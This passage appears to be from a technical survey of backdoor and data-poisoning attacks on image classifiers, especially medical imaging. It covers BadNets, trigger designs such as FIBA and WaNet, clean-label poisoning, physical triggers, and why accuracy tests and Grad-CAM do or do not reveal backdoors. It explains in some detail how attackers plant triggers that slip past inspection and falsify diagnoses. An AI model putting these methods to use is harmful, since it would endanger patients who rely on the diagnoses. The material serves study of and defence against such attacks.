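where ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on one image. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, describe this as training on two tasks at once, a clean task and a backdoor task. The developer does not know that the backdoor task exists. The training program reads one list of images and labels and computes one average, and the attacker has written some of the entries. By lowering the loss on everything in the dataset, the developer does the attacker's work.

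### BadNets and the first poisoning experiments

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on images the company has not seen. The user specifies the network's design, so a dishonest company cannot add a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the classifier. *BadNets* asks whether poisoned training data could make a single ordinary network both classify images and change its answer when the trigger is present.

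BadNets first tested the attack on handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the original images. The paper tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normal network's, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the digits it was added to.

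Gu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a detector of US traffic signs, using three triggers about the size of a Post-it note, which were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for the normal network. The loss was larger for clean speed-limit signs, the target class, where accuracy was 88% for the normal network but 76% for the one with the bomb trigger. A tester who checked each class separately might have noticed the difference. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That was a single photograph, but it showed that someone could apply a trigger without editing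 an image file.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker, who can add a few images to the training set but doesn't know the network's design or see the other training data. They attacked a face recognition system trained on faces from a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The trigger was a pair of glasses, which they pasted onto faces relabelled as the target person. A few dozen such images were enough for the network to identify around 90% of faces with the glasses as that person. Other glasses had no such effect. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.8% for a network trained without the poisoned images.

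Chen and colleagues found that the trigger can be fainter in the training images than in the attack itself. They blended a random pattern into 115 training images at 20% strength, which is hard to see. In testing, the pattern worked on only 2% of faces at 10% strength but on 97% at 50% strength. Someone who inspects the training set would see only the faint version. Success also depended on the choice of pattern. When the researchers blended glasses into 57 training images at 20% strength, purple sunglasses worked on more than 90% of faces and large black-framed glasses on 7%. When five volunteers wore real glasses in front of a camera, the results varied from person to person.

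The BadNets method works on medical images too. Feng and colleagues added a small white patch to a tenth of the training images for a classifier of eight skin conditions. Accuracy on clean images was 86.1%, almost the same as without the attack, and the attack success rate was 99.9%.

### Why a network learns the trigger

A toy classifier makes the reason visible. Take 1,000 training X-rays, of which 500 show the shadow of pneumonia and 500 do not. The attacker picks 20 of the diseased ones, stamps a white square in the corner and relabels them healthy. The classifier computes the score

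z = −3 + 6a − vs,

where a is 1 if the shadow is present and 0 if not, s is 1 if the stamp is present and 0 if not, and v is the weight on the stamp. The sigmoid function turns z into the probability of pneumonia.

Suppose v starts at 0, so the stamp has no effect on the score. Every X-ray with the shadow scores 3, which gives a pneumonia probability of 0.95, and every X-ray without it scores −3, which gives a probability of 0.05. Each of the 980 untouched images has a loss of about 0.05, for a total of 48. Each of the 20 stamped images also has a pneumonia probability of 0.95, but its label is now "healthy", so its loss is 3.05, for a total of 61. Two per cent of the images therefore account for more than half of the total loss, and training will adjust the classifier to reduce it.

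Lowering the shadow's weight from 6 to 3 would reduce the loss on the 20 stamped images by 47, but raise the loss on the 480 correctly labelled cases of pneumonia by 309. Raising v to 6 works far better. The stamped images then score −3, and their loss falls from 61 to 1. The other 980 images have s = 0, so v doesn't affect them. The model still gives a new patient with pneumonia a probability of 0.95 without the stamp, but 0.05 with it, and a test set of clean X-rays would give the same results as before.

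Relabelling speeds this up. Each stamped image labelled "healthy" pushes v upward with a force equal to the image's current pneumonia probability, which is 0.95 for the relabelled images. If the attacker had instead stamped 20 healthy X-rays and kept their labels, the probability would have been 0.05 and the push about twenty times weaker, because the classifier already had those images right. An attacker who wants every label to look correct therefore has to make the images harder to classify. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (Schulth, Berghoff and Neu, 2022) describes an attack that does this by using PGD on a surrogate model to spoil the image's useful features before adding the trigger.

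The toy case depends on two assumptions. One is that the stamp never appears on clean images. Manoj and Blum proved a general version of the toy case for linear classifiers: if clean images never vary in some direction, a trigger pointing in that direction can plant a backdoor while the classifier remains accurate on clean data. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because when images have many more dimensions than the clean data use, a random pattern will mostly lie in the unused ones.

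The other assumption is that v can grow as large as necessary. If a limit on the weights stopped v at 3, a stamped pneumonia X-ray would score 0, on the boundary between the two classes. Manoj and Blum showed that when training limits the size of the weights and the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes, no classifier can fit a sufficiently poisoned training set with the usual safety margin. The developer would see from the remaining error that something is wrong. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports training settings at which models were accurate on clean images and also resisted backdoors, so whether a backdoor takes hold depends on the training settings as well as the data.

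Deep networks have millions of weights, and no single one detects the trigger, but some networks develop filters or neurons that respond specifically to it. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in their digit networks. They found no such filters in a traffic-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

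Deep networks also tend to learn the trigger early. Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, with nine different attacks. In all nine, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. They argue that this is unavoidable because a trigger that is hard to learn would need many more poisoned images. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most of its tests. In some BadNets runs, however, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones and the trigger still worked very reliably on test images, so fast learning is a common but not a necessary sign of a backdoor.

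### Poisoning without a backdoor, and backdoors without poisoning

Most poisoning research before 2017 aimed to make a model less accurate overall. For instance, an attacker might relabel randomly chosen pneumonia X-rays as healthy so that the classifier misses more cases. This is not a backdoor, because the model fails on clean images without any trigger. It is also easier to notice than a backdoor. Gu and colleagues point out that a validation set would have revealed an earlier attack that caused errors on a whole class.

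Other attackers want to change the result for one particular image. Suppose someone wants a classifier to call one patient's scan healthy, and knows the network that the developer will fine-tune. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method called feature collision. The attacker starts from a scan x₀ that really is healthy and looks for an altered version x that minimises

‖g(x) − g(x*)‖² + β‖x − x₀‖²,

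where x* is the patient's scan and g is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features. The term on the left makes the altered scan resemble the patient's scan inside the network. The term on the right keeps it looking like the healthy original, so its label, "healthy", is correct. After training on several such scans, the classifier treats that whole region of feature space as healthy, including x*. The attacker does not have to touch the patient's scan, and cannot use the attack on anyone else by adding a pattern.

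One attack by Chen and colleagues falls between the two categories. They added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training set, labeled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network then identified the photograph, and new noisy copies of it, as the other person. They call this a backdoor whose key is a single image. Under the definition used here, however, it is poisoning aimed at one image, because there is no B that would carry the effect to other faces.

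Accidental labelling mistakes also put wrong answers into the training data, but random ones do not create a trigger. If the 20 relabelled X-rays in the toy example had no stamp, the only feature they shared would be the shadow, which also appears in the 480 correctly labelled cases. The best the classifier could do is give all 500 a pneumonia probability of 0.96, the share labelled correctly. A deep network may memorise some of the 20 individually, but this gives an attacker no pattern to add to another patient's X-ray. Mistakes can create a trigger if they cluster around a visible feature, for example if one hospital's software often mislabels pneumonia and the hospital's scanner prints a logo on every image.

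An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the dataset. Gu and colleagues allowed their dishonest trainer to set the network's parameters by hand, and Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that edit a published model file or flip individual bits in a computer's memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the attack into the code that computes the loss. This code creates poisoned images during training, so the stored dataset stays clean. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), even checking that the program ran as prescribed may not rule out a backdoor, because a malicious trainer can plant one by manipulating the random numbers used in training. All of these attacks can produce a model that meets both conditions. However, tampering with parameters or code doesn't always create a backdoor, since an attacker could use the same access simply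 to ruin the model.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. A classifier can lower its loss by putting weight on the drain, just as the toy classifier put weight on the stamp. If B(x) means "add a drain to the image", the classifier may report pneumothorax for B(x) even when the lung is healthy.

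Such shortcuts occur in real classifiers. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) found that networks could identify very accurately which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so recognising the hospital helped to predict the label. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that COVID-19 detectors relied on features such as the markers at the edge of the X-ray, and performed worse at new hospitals.

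Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats, which left the images plausible and correctly labelled. A network trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other pictures as cats when they contained a hat. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the photograph showed.

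In medicine, some of those assumptions are reasonable. A radiologist would recognize that a small black square doesn't belong on an X-ray, but an attacker could get past that check by using a chest drain or hospital marker as the trigger. Schulth and colleagues cite experiments in which a detection method that works well on standard backdoors did only slightly better than guessing on unplanned shortcuts. This is probably because standard backdoor images have labels that contradict their content, whereas X-rays showing a drain are usually labeled correctly because the patient did have a collapsed lung.

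A shortcut also tends to cause errors on clean images. A patient with an untreated collapsed lung has no drain, so the classifier is more likely to miss the patients who most need the diagnosis. A patient whose lung has recovered may still have the drain and get a false alarm. A well-chosen trigger almost never appears by accident, so a backdoor causes no such errors. This difference is one of degree, because a shortcut based on a rare feature would barely reduce ordinary accuracy and would meet both conditions.

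The equations describe how a model behaves, and an attacker and an accident can produce the same behaviour. Calling something a backdoor therefore also means claiming that someone planted it. If a hospital discovers that a marker in the corner of an image changes its classifier's diagnosis, investigators may not be able to tell from the model alone whether anyone intended this. They would have to find out where the training images came from and who could have altered them. Even if the marker's effect is accidental, someone who discovers it can misuse it by adding the marker to a patient's X-ray, but this would be an evasion attack because the attacker did nothing to the model.

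## Triggers: the patterns that activate a backdoor

A white square in the corner of an X-ray is easy for a network to learn, but anyone who opens the file can see it. Researchers have since designed much fainter triggers. However, resizing the image may destroy a pattern too faint for a radiologist to notice, and an attacker usually has to edit the image file to add it.

### Patches, blended images and warps

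Nwadike and colleagues put black square patches of between 1 × 1 and 4 × 4 pixels on chest X-rays and found that even a single pixel could work as a trigger. Larger patches are more reliable, though. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored networks on digits and everyday photographs, and found that the size of the trigger mattered more than the poisoning rate. Patch size also mattered in a medical study. In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted harmless backdoors in medical segmentation models, which outline an organ or tumour pixel by pixel, so that the owner of a stolen model could prove where it came from. On colonoscopy images of 256 × 256 pixels, the success rate was 54% with a patch size of 2 pixels and 99% with a patch size of 4.

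These sizes refer to the image the network receives. If a hospital shrinks an X-ray from 3000 × 2000 pixels to 224 × 224, a 4 × 4 patch corresponds to about 54 × 36 pixels on the original. An attacker at the scanner therefore needs a bigger mark than an attacker who can edit the resized file. Patches look the same on every poisoned image, so an inspector who notices one can search the training set for the rest.

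A blended trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image, so no single spot looks wrong. According to Abbasi and colleagues, triggers that are harder to see are often easier to destroy, by physical changes or by the random flips, crops and rotations that developers apply to training images. Some attacks use a neural network to hide a short code in each image as faint noise. This noise differs from one image to the next, so an inspector has no repeated pattern to look for.

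Abbasi and colleagues also describe triggers that appear only after resizing. The attacker changes only the pixels that the resizing program will keep, so the full-size image looks normal and the smaller copy contains the trigger. This attack would be suited to a hospital where the radiologist views the original X-ray and the classifier receives a reduced copy.

WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's method, warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. The attacker generates a small grid of random offsets and smoothly enlarges it to the size of the image, so that every pixel has its own offset. Each pixel takes its value from the point its offset indicates, a very short distance away. The attacker uses the same offsets for every image. People are poor at noticing such small shifts.

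A network trained on these images might learn to react to any warp, which would make the backdoor easy to set off by accident. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet therefore warps 10% of the training images and relabels them with the target class, warps another 20% with random noise added and keeps their correct labels, and leaves the rest unchanged. The network learns from the second group to ignore warps other than the attacker's. The attacker has to alter 30% of the images, which is far easier for someone who runs the training than for someone who can only contribute data.

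### FIBA: a trigger in the frequency spectrum

Feng and colleagues designed FIBA for medical images, and it hides the trigger in an image's frequency spectrum. The method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each wave has a frequency (how closely its stripes lie together and which way they run), an amplitude (how strong the contrast between its stripes is) and a phase (where the bright stripes fall). Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. For an image x of H × W pixels, the transform computes

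F(m, n) = Σₕ,𝓌 x(h, w) · exp(−2πi(hm/H + wn/W)),

a complex number for each frequency (m, n). Its length is the amplitude A and its angle is the phase P. A colour image has one such spectrum for each colour channel.

The phase determines where things are. If someone changes the amplitudes of a photograph moderately and keeps its phases, the outlines stay in place and a viewer still recognises the subject. FIBA therefore changes only amplitudes, and proceeds as follows:

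1. The attacker picks a trigger image t, which can be any everyday photograph, and computes the spectra of t and of the medical image x.
2. A mask M selects the low frequencies. It is 1 for frequencies within a fraction β of the centre of the spectrum and 0 elsewhere. With β = 0.10, as in the experiments, it covers about 4% of all frequencies.
3. Inside the mask, the attacker blends the two amplitudes: A′ = [(1 − α)Aₓ + αAₜ]M + Aₓ(1 − M).
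4. The inverse Fourier transform combines the new amplitudes with the medical image's own phases: x′ = F⁻¹(A′, Pₓ).

For skin images, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.15. Suppose a low-frequency wave has an amplitude of 0.2 in the skin image and 0.6 in the trigger photograph. The new amplitude is 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.26. The wave's stripes gain 30% in contrast but stay where they were. The image's average brightness is its lowest frequency, so it shifts too. If the average is 0.60 in the skin image and 0.40 in the photograph, it becomes 0.57.

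Most photographs have broadly similar low-frequency amplitudes, so other photographs used in place of the trigger photograph activated the backdoor 83.05% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers used a method similar to WaNet's. They added a second group of altered images, as large as the poisoned group, made with 1,000 other photographs and given their correct labels. The activation rate for other photographs fell to 7.21%, while the real trigger's success rate dropped by only 0.36 percentage points. This method doubles the number of images the attacker has to alter.

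Feng and colleagues tested the attack on ISIC-2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions covering eight diagnoses. They trained a ResNet-50 on two thirds of the images and tested it on the remaining third, rotating so that each third served as the test set. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images, and the target class was actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage.

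| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.15% | – |
| White patch, 6 × 6 pixels (BadNets) | 86.07% | 99.85% |
| Blended image, 15% | 85.93% | 99.92% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 85.33% | 99.35% |
| Different noise in each image | 84.43% | 99.33% |
| Frequency spectrum (FIBA) | 85.43% | 99.53% |

Every trigger worked more than 99% of the time, so on this task FIBA is no more effective than a white square. The choice of target diagnosis made no difference either. Someone trying to hide a melanoma would choose "melanocytic nevus", an ordinary mole, as the target class, and FIBA succeeded on 99.50% of images with that target.

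Feng and colleagues argue that FIBA is harder to notice than other triggers. In their examples the altered images look natural, though they did not ask dermatologists to pick them out. They also made heat maps of the regions that most influenced each diagnosis. With the patch, blended and warp triggers, the maps highlighted unusual places, which revealed the attack, but with FIBA they resembled those of a clean model. FIBA also evaded three automated defences, and in a fourth it produced the weakest warning signal of all the triggers compared. The trigger can still become visible if it is too strong. On CT scans, abnormal shading appeared once α exceeded 0.2.

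FIBA is also promoted for tasks other than classification. In a test on kidney CT scans, it made a segmentation model label 71.44% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney, compared with 21.66% for WaNet, whose warp shifts the pixels that the model has to label. But the blended trigger reached 67.60%, and its difference from FIBA is within the variation between runs. On a third task, finding artefacts in endoscopy video, all four methods did badly, and FIBA did best at 16.63%.

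Defenders can also look for triggers in an image's frequency spectrum. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, describe defences that group training images by their frequency content or train a classifier to recognise the irregularities that triggers leave in the spectrum. Their attack tries to evade inspection of both the picture and the spectrum. It extracts features from clean images, embeds them in the spectrum as the trigger, and then limits how far any pixel may change.

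### Clean-label poisoning

A melanoma labelled "harmless mole" looks wrong to a dermatologist who reviews the dataset, however faint the trigger. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. To make a classifier call melanomas harmless, the attacker would alter photographs of moles that really are harmless. A reviewer who compares labels with images then finds no errors. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) traces the method to work by Turner and colleagues in 2019.

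A network tends to learn little about the trigger from correctly labelled examples because, as *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) explains, their content already fits the label. In the toy pneumonia classifier, a stamped healthy X-ray with its correct label raised the stamp's weight about one-twentieth as much as a relabelled pneumonia case did.

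The PGD-based attack that Schulth and colleagues describe restores the training images' strong effect on the stamp's weight. Suppose the attacker uses PGD to make the toy classifier detect a shadow in a healthy X-ray, then adds the stamp. A radiologist still sees a healthy lung and agrees with the label, but the classifier now gives a pneumonia probability of 0.95, so training on the image changes the stamp's weight as much as training on a relabelled one would. The attacker has to prepare these images before the developer's model exists, and so must compute the changes on a surrogate model. The changes may work poorly on the developer's model if the surrogate differs from it.

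The attacker also needs enough images of the target class. Only about 1% of the X-rays in ChestX-ray8 are labeled "pneumonia", so a clean-label attack that aims to produce false pneumonia diagnoses could poison at most about 1% of the dataset. An attack that hides disease can poison healthy images instead, which are plentiful.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* concludes that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in vision-language models, also describes them as weaker but stealthier. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), however, reports a highly effective attack that poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires the attacker to know only what typical images of the target class look like. The trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026) is even simpler to prepare, because it comes from a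 formula and requires no data. These results come from outside medicine.

Few studies have tested clean-label poisoning on medical images. The closest is *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026), which uses the technique defensively to watermark chest X-ray datasets, so that the owner can later show that someone trained a model on them without permission. A network generates a different faint change for each X-ray, placed in the regions that matter most to the image, and the labels stay correct. Kulkarni and colleagues developed this method because fixed patterns designed for everyday photographs transfer poorly to large scans with subtle anatomy, a problem an attacker would also face.

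A clean-label attack, which keeps the labels correct, is worth the extra effort when a specialist verifies every image, because the specialist would probably catch relabelled melanomas. Keeping labels correct helps the attacker less in a collection like ChestX-ray8, where the software-generated labels already contain many errors and a few more would attract little attention.

### What could serve as a trigger in a clinic

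All the triggers so far require someone to edit a file. A physical trigger would be an object or mark that a person can place in view of the camera or scanner, such as a dot of coloured ink beside a mole, a metal letter on an X-ray plate, or an electrode left on the chest. Like any trigger, it should be rare in ordinary images, or they will keep activating the backdoor when the attacker doesn't intend it.

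Many obvious candidates for a trigger are too common in clean images. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) searched ISIC-2019, the collection on which Feng and colleagues tested FIBA, for marks unrelated to the disease. They found dark corners or borders in 9,187 images, ruler marks in 3,445 and surgical ink in 621. A ruler would be a poor trigger because about one image in seven already has one. The clean images with rulers would make the backdoor harder to train, and if the model learned it anyway, clean accuracy would fall noticeably. Ink appears in only 2.5% of the images and in several colours, so ink of an unusual colour or shape would be rare enough to use as a trigger.

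Skin classifiers already attend to marks such as rulers without any attacker. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that heat maps of a model's attention consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner, and cites an earlier experiment in which classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the image. A network that can diagnose from the surroundings alone would easily learn to respond to an ink dot used as a trigger.

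Yu and colleagues measured how often natural artefacts activate a backdoor by giving unmodified colonoscopy images to three backdoored segmentation models. When the trigger was a black edge, which colonoscopy images often have naturally, between 43% and 56% of the images activated the backdoor. When it was a coloured patch, about 15% of images did so in two of the models, but almost none did in the third, a large pretrained model called SAM. Five senior clinicians then looked at a mixture of original and triggered images without knowing which were which. They could not distinguish images with black edges or noise from the originals. They noticed the patches and text but judged that neither affected the diagnosis. The black edge looks like an ordinary artefact, which is why the clinicians missed it and why it caused the most false activations.

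A person who sticks a marker on a patient cannot place it exactly, so a physical trigger also has to work despite changes in position and angle. On the colonoscopy images, Yu and colleagues' patch still worked 98% of the time at twice its original size and 97% when rotated by 30 degrees, but 81% when moved to another corner. On three other kinds of medical image, moving it made little difference. They made all these changes by editing image files, so the results don't account for variation in lighting, focus or the curve of a patient's skin.

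Almost all tests of real objects as triggers come from outside medicine. Abbasi and colleagues conclude from these tests that sunglasses, stickers and similar objects can be very effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that triggers that are meaningful features of a scene, such as an object beside the subject, have been studied less than artificial patterns. Until recently, physical attacks also needed false labels. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* describes an attack that instead makes invisible changes to correctly labelled training images. A model trained on these images responds to a real object that never appeared in them.

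There is very little evidence on physical triggers in medicine. No well-known study from 2025 or 2026 has placed a physical trigger on patients, imaged them and measured how often a backdoored classifier responded. Medical experiments with realistic triggers usually insert them digitally. *BAPLe* (Hanif et al., 2024), for example, does this with a trigger that combines patterns common in medical images with learned noise. The ink dot is a plausible trigger because skin classifiers readily use such marks, but it is untested.

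Attackers can also put the trigger in the raw measurements from which software reconstructs a CT or MRI image. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*. Reconstruction transforms the data so thoroughly that a hand-drawn pattern might come out distorted or leave visible streaks, so they used training to find a trigger that survives it without spoiling the image. The attacker must still tamper with the scanner's data, but if the attack succeeds, the hospital's archive receives an image that already carries the trigger, and investigators have no clean copy to compare it with.

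## Why accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor

A hospital that tests a classifier on clean images checks the first backdoor condition, f(x) = y, but not the second, f(B(x)) = t. In the toy pneumonia classifier, the weight on the stamp does not affect the output for unstamped X-rays, so no test on them, however large, can reveal it.

This argument depends on the trigger being rare. Suppose it appears by chance in one clean X-ray in 10,000. A test set of 420 images, the size used for CheXNet, then has a 96% chance of containing no images with the trigger. If it did contain one, that image would add only one error to the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

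An accuracy test can reveal a backdoor if the trigger is common in clean images, as the black edge is in colonoscopy images. Yu and colleagues found that standard backdoored segmentation models score sharply lower on clean medical images, which they attribute to accidental activations of the backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes an extreme case, in which a bank pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier and then tests it on customers the company has not seen. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An applicant who buys a signature from the company can get approved by making tiny changes to the application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key could feasibly find even one input on which the original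 and backdoored models differ, so choosing test cases more cleverly would not help the bank. However, this attack requires building the model. Someone who only contributes X-rays to a dataset could not plant such a backdoor, and poisoned data tends to leave statistical traces.

### A test on chest X-rays

Nwadike and colleagues tested the argument on an enlarged release of ChestX-ray8, which has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and labels for 14 findings. They put a black square on 40% of the training images and trained DenseNet-121, the network design behind CheXNet, four times with different random seeds. They assumed that the attacker can add images to the dataset but does not know the training settings, and that the user trusts any model that reaches a fixed minimum score on an independent test set.

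Because the classifier is multi-label, the researchers pooled the outputs for all findings and all images into one AUROC. This is the chance that a random finding labelled "present" gets a higher probability than a random finding labelled "absent". They calculated it in three ways:

- **AUROC-NN** (normal image, normal label) compares the outputs for clean images with the true labels, as an ordinary test does.
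- **AUROC-TT** (triggered image, triggered label) compares the outputs for triggered images with the attacker's labels, in which the target finding is present and all others are absent.
- **AUROC-TN** (triggered image, normal label) compares the outputs for triggered images with the true labels. A low value means that the trigger has spoiled the diagnosis.

Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, and the attacker's target is pneumonia. Without the trigger, the classifier gives enlarged heart, fluid and pneumonia probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. With the trigger, it gives them 0.01, 0.02 and 0.99. On these three outputs, AUROC-NN and AUROC-TT are both 1 and AUROC-TN is 0. With all 14 outputs, AUROC-TN would be nearer 0.5, because the two true findings would outrank about half of the other eleven absent findings by chance.

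The attack success rate in this study is the share of triggered X-rays from patients without the target finding to which the model assigns at least a certain probability of that finding. The table gives the highest value each measure reached after any epoch (one pass through the training data), averaged over the four runs.

| Measure | No poisoning | 1 × 1 pixel | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
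| AUROC-NN | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.850 |
| AUROC-TT | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUROC-TN | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.727 |
| Attack success, probability ≥ 0.6 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Attack success, probability ≥ 0.9 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

With the 3 × 3 trigger, the backdoored model scored 0.851 on clean images, and the unpoisoned control scored 0.846. This difference is far smaller than the standard deviation of the control's scores between runs, which was 0.045. A user who required a score of at least 0.84 would have accepted the backdoored model, although it matched the attacker's labels on every triggered image. The same user would have rejected the models with the two smallest triggers, but would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor, because a score of 0.824 looks like ordinary inaccuracy.

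### How far the numbers can be trusted

A poisoning rate of 40% is very high. Every poisoned image has the target finding as its only label, so at least 40% of the training set would have that label. If the target were pneumonia, which only about 1% of the images actually show, anyone who counted the labels would notice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can contribute only a few images. But a high rate makes it harder to keep the model accurate on clean images, so it is a demanding test of whether a backdoor can stay hidden. The result is also not limited to high rates, since the white patch that Feng and colleagues tested on skin images barely lowered clean accuracy at a rate of 10%.

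Reporting the best epoch for each measure is a more serious problem. A developer keeps one version of the model, and the highest clean score may come from a different epoch than the highest attack success. This probably happened with the two smallest triggers. Their highest AUROC-TN equals their highest clean score, 0.824, which suggests that at some point in training the model diagnosed triggered images as well as clean ones. The researchers' plot of the worst epochs also shows much lower attack success for these triggers than for the larger ones.

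For the 3 × 3 trigger, Nwadike and colleagues report that average attack success at the 0.6 threshold never fell below 99.4%, so the backdoor would have worked whichever version of the model the developer kept. At the 0.9 threshold, the lowest value was 67.4%. The clean score ranged from 0.813 to 0.851. Moving the trigger to a random place in each image made little difference, with attack success at the 0.6 threshold still at least 96.3%.

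The unpoisoned control also makes the headline success rates less impressive. It had never seen the trigger, yet at the 0.6 threshold it reported the target finding in 57.4% of the patients who did not have it. The trigger can take credit only for the rise from 57.4% to 99.9%. The rise at the 0.9 threshold, from 26.8% to 99.8%, is better evidence. (The control's figures are also maxima and varied widely between runs, so its typical false-alarm rate may have been lower.)

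The control's AUROC-TT of 0.852 looks high for a model without a backdoor because the attacker's labels are the same for every image. Any network that usually gives the target finding a higher probability than most other findings will score well against them. The perfect 1.000 should therefore be compared with 0.852, not with 0.5, the score for random guessing. The fall in AUROC-TN, from 0.848 in the control to 0.704 or lower with the 3 × 3 trigger, is more direct evidence that the trigger damages the diagnosis.

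### When the test set contains triggered images

A test set might include some triggered images, for example if a hospital measures accuracy on its own patients while an attacker is using the backdoor. Nwadike and colleagues mixed clean and triggered images in different proportions. When 0.1% of the images carried the trigger, the highest AUROC was 0.852. It fell to 0.847 at 1%, 0.761 at 10% and 0.662 at 50%.

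A backdoor hardly changes a classifier's accuracy when few test images carry the trigger, because accuracy is an average over all the images. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean images and wrong on every triggered one. If 1% of the test images carry the trigger, its accuracy falls from 90% to 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%. With 1,000 test images, chance typically moves the accuracy by about as much. But if a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays a year, an attacker who puts the trigger on 1% of them falsifies 100 diagnoses.

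An attacker who uses the backdoor sparingly can escape notice even when the hospital monitors accuracy after installing the classifier. Such monitoring also requires a confirmed diagnosis for each new patient. Someone who looked at the misclassified images one by one would have a better chance of detecting the attack, because they might notice the same black square in many of them.

### Looking for the trigger with Grad-CAM

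As another check, Nwadike and colleagues propose looking at which part of the image the classifier used. They made heat maps, also called saliency maps, with Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016).

A convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image particular patterns occur. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map and yᶜ the score for diagnosis c before the network turns it into a probability. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight,

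αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average effect on the diagnosis score of a slight increase in one cell of that map. The saliency map is then

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that only regions that raise the score remain.

Suppose one feature map responds to black squares. It has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in the cell that contains the trigger, so it adds 2 to the saliency map there. Another feature map responds to lung texture. It has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 in a cell over the lung, so it adds only 0.3 there. The software colours the trigger's cell red and the lung's cell blue.

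DenseNet-121 reduces a 224 × 224 image to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and a 3 × 3 trigger fills less than 1% of a cell. Grad-CAM can therefore show roughly where the trigger is but cannot outline it.

Nwadike and colleagues compared heat maps of one X-ray with and without the trigger, after 1, 4 and 12 epochs of training. The final layer's map was hottest over the middle of the lungs on the clean version, but the heat moved toward the breastbone, where the trigger was, on the triggered version. Maps from a layer in the middle of the network located the trigger more precisely, especially after 1 and 4 epochs, though they also highlighted some irrelevant areas on the clean version. The researchers conclude that such maps can help radiologists question suspicious predictions.

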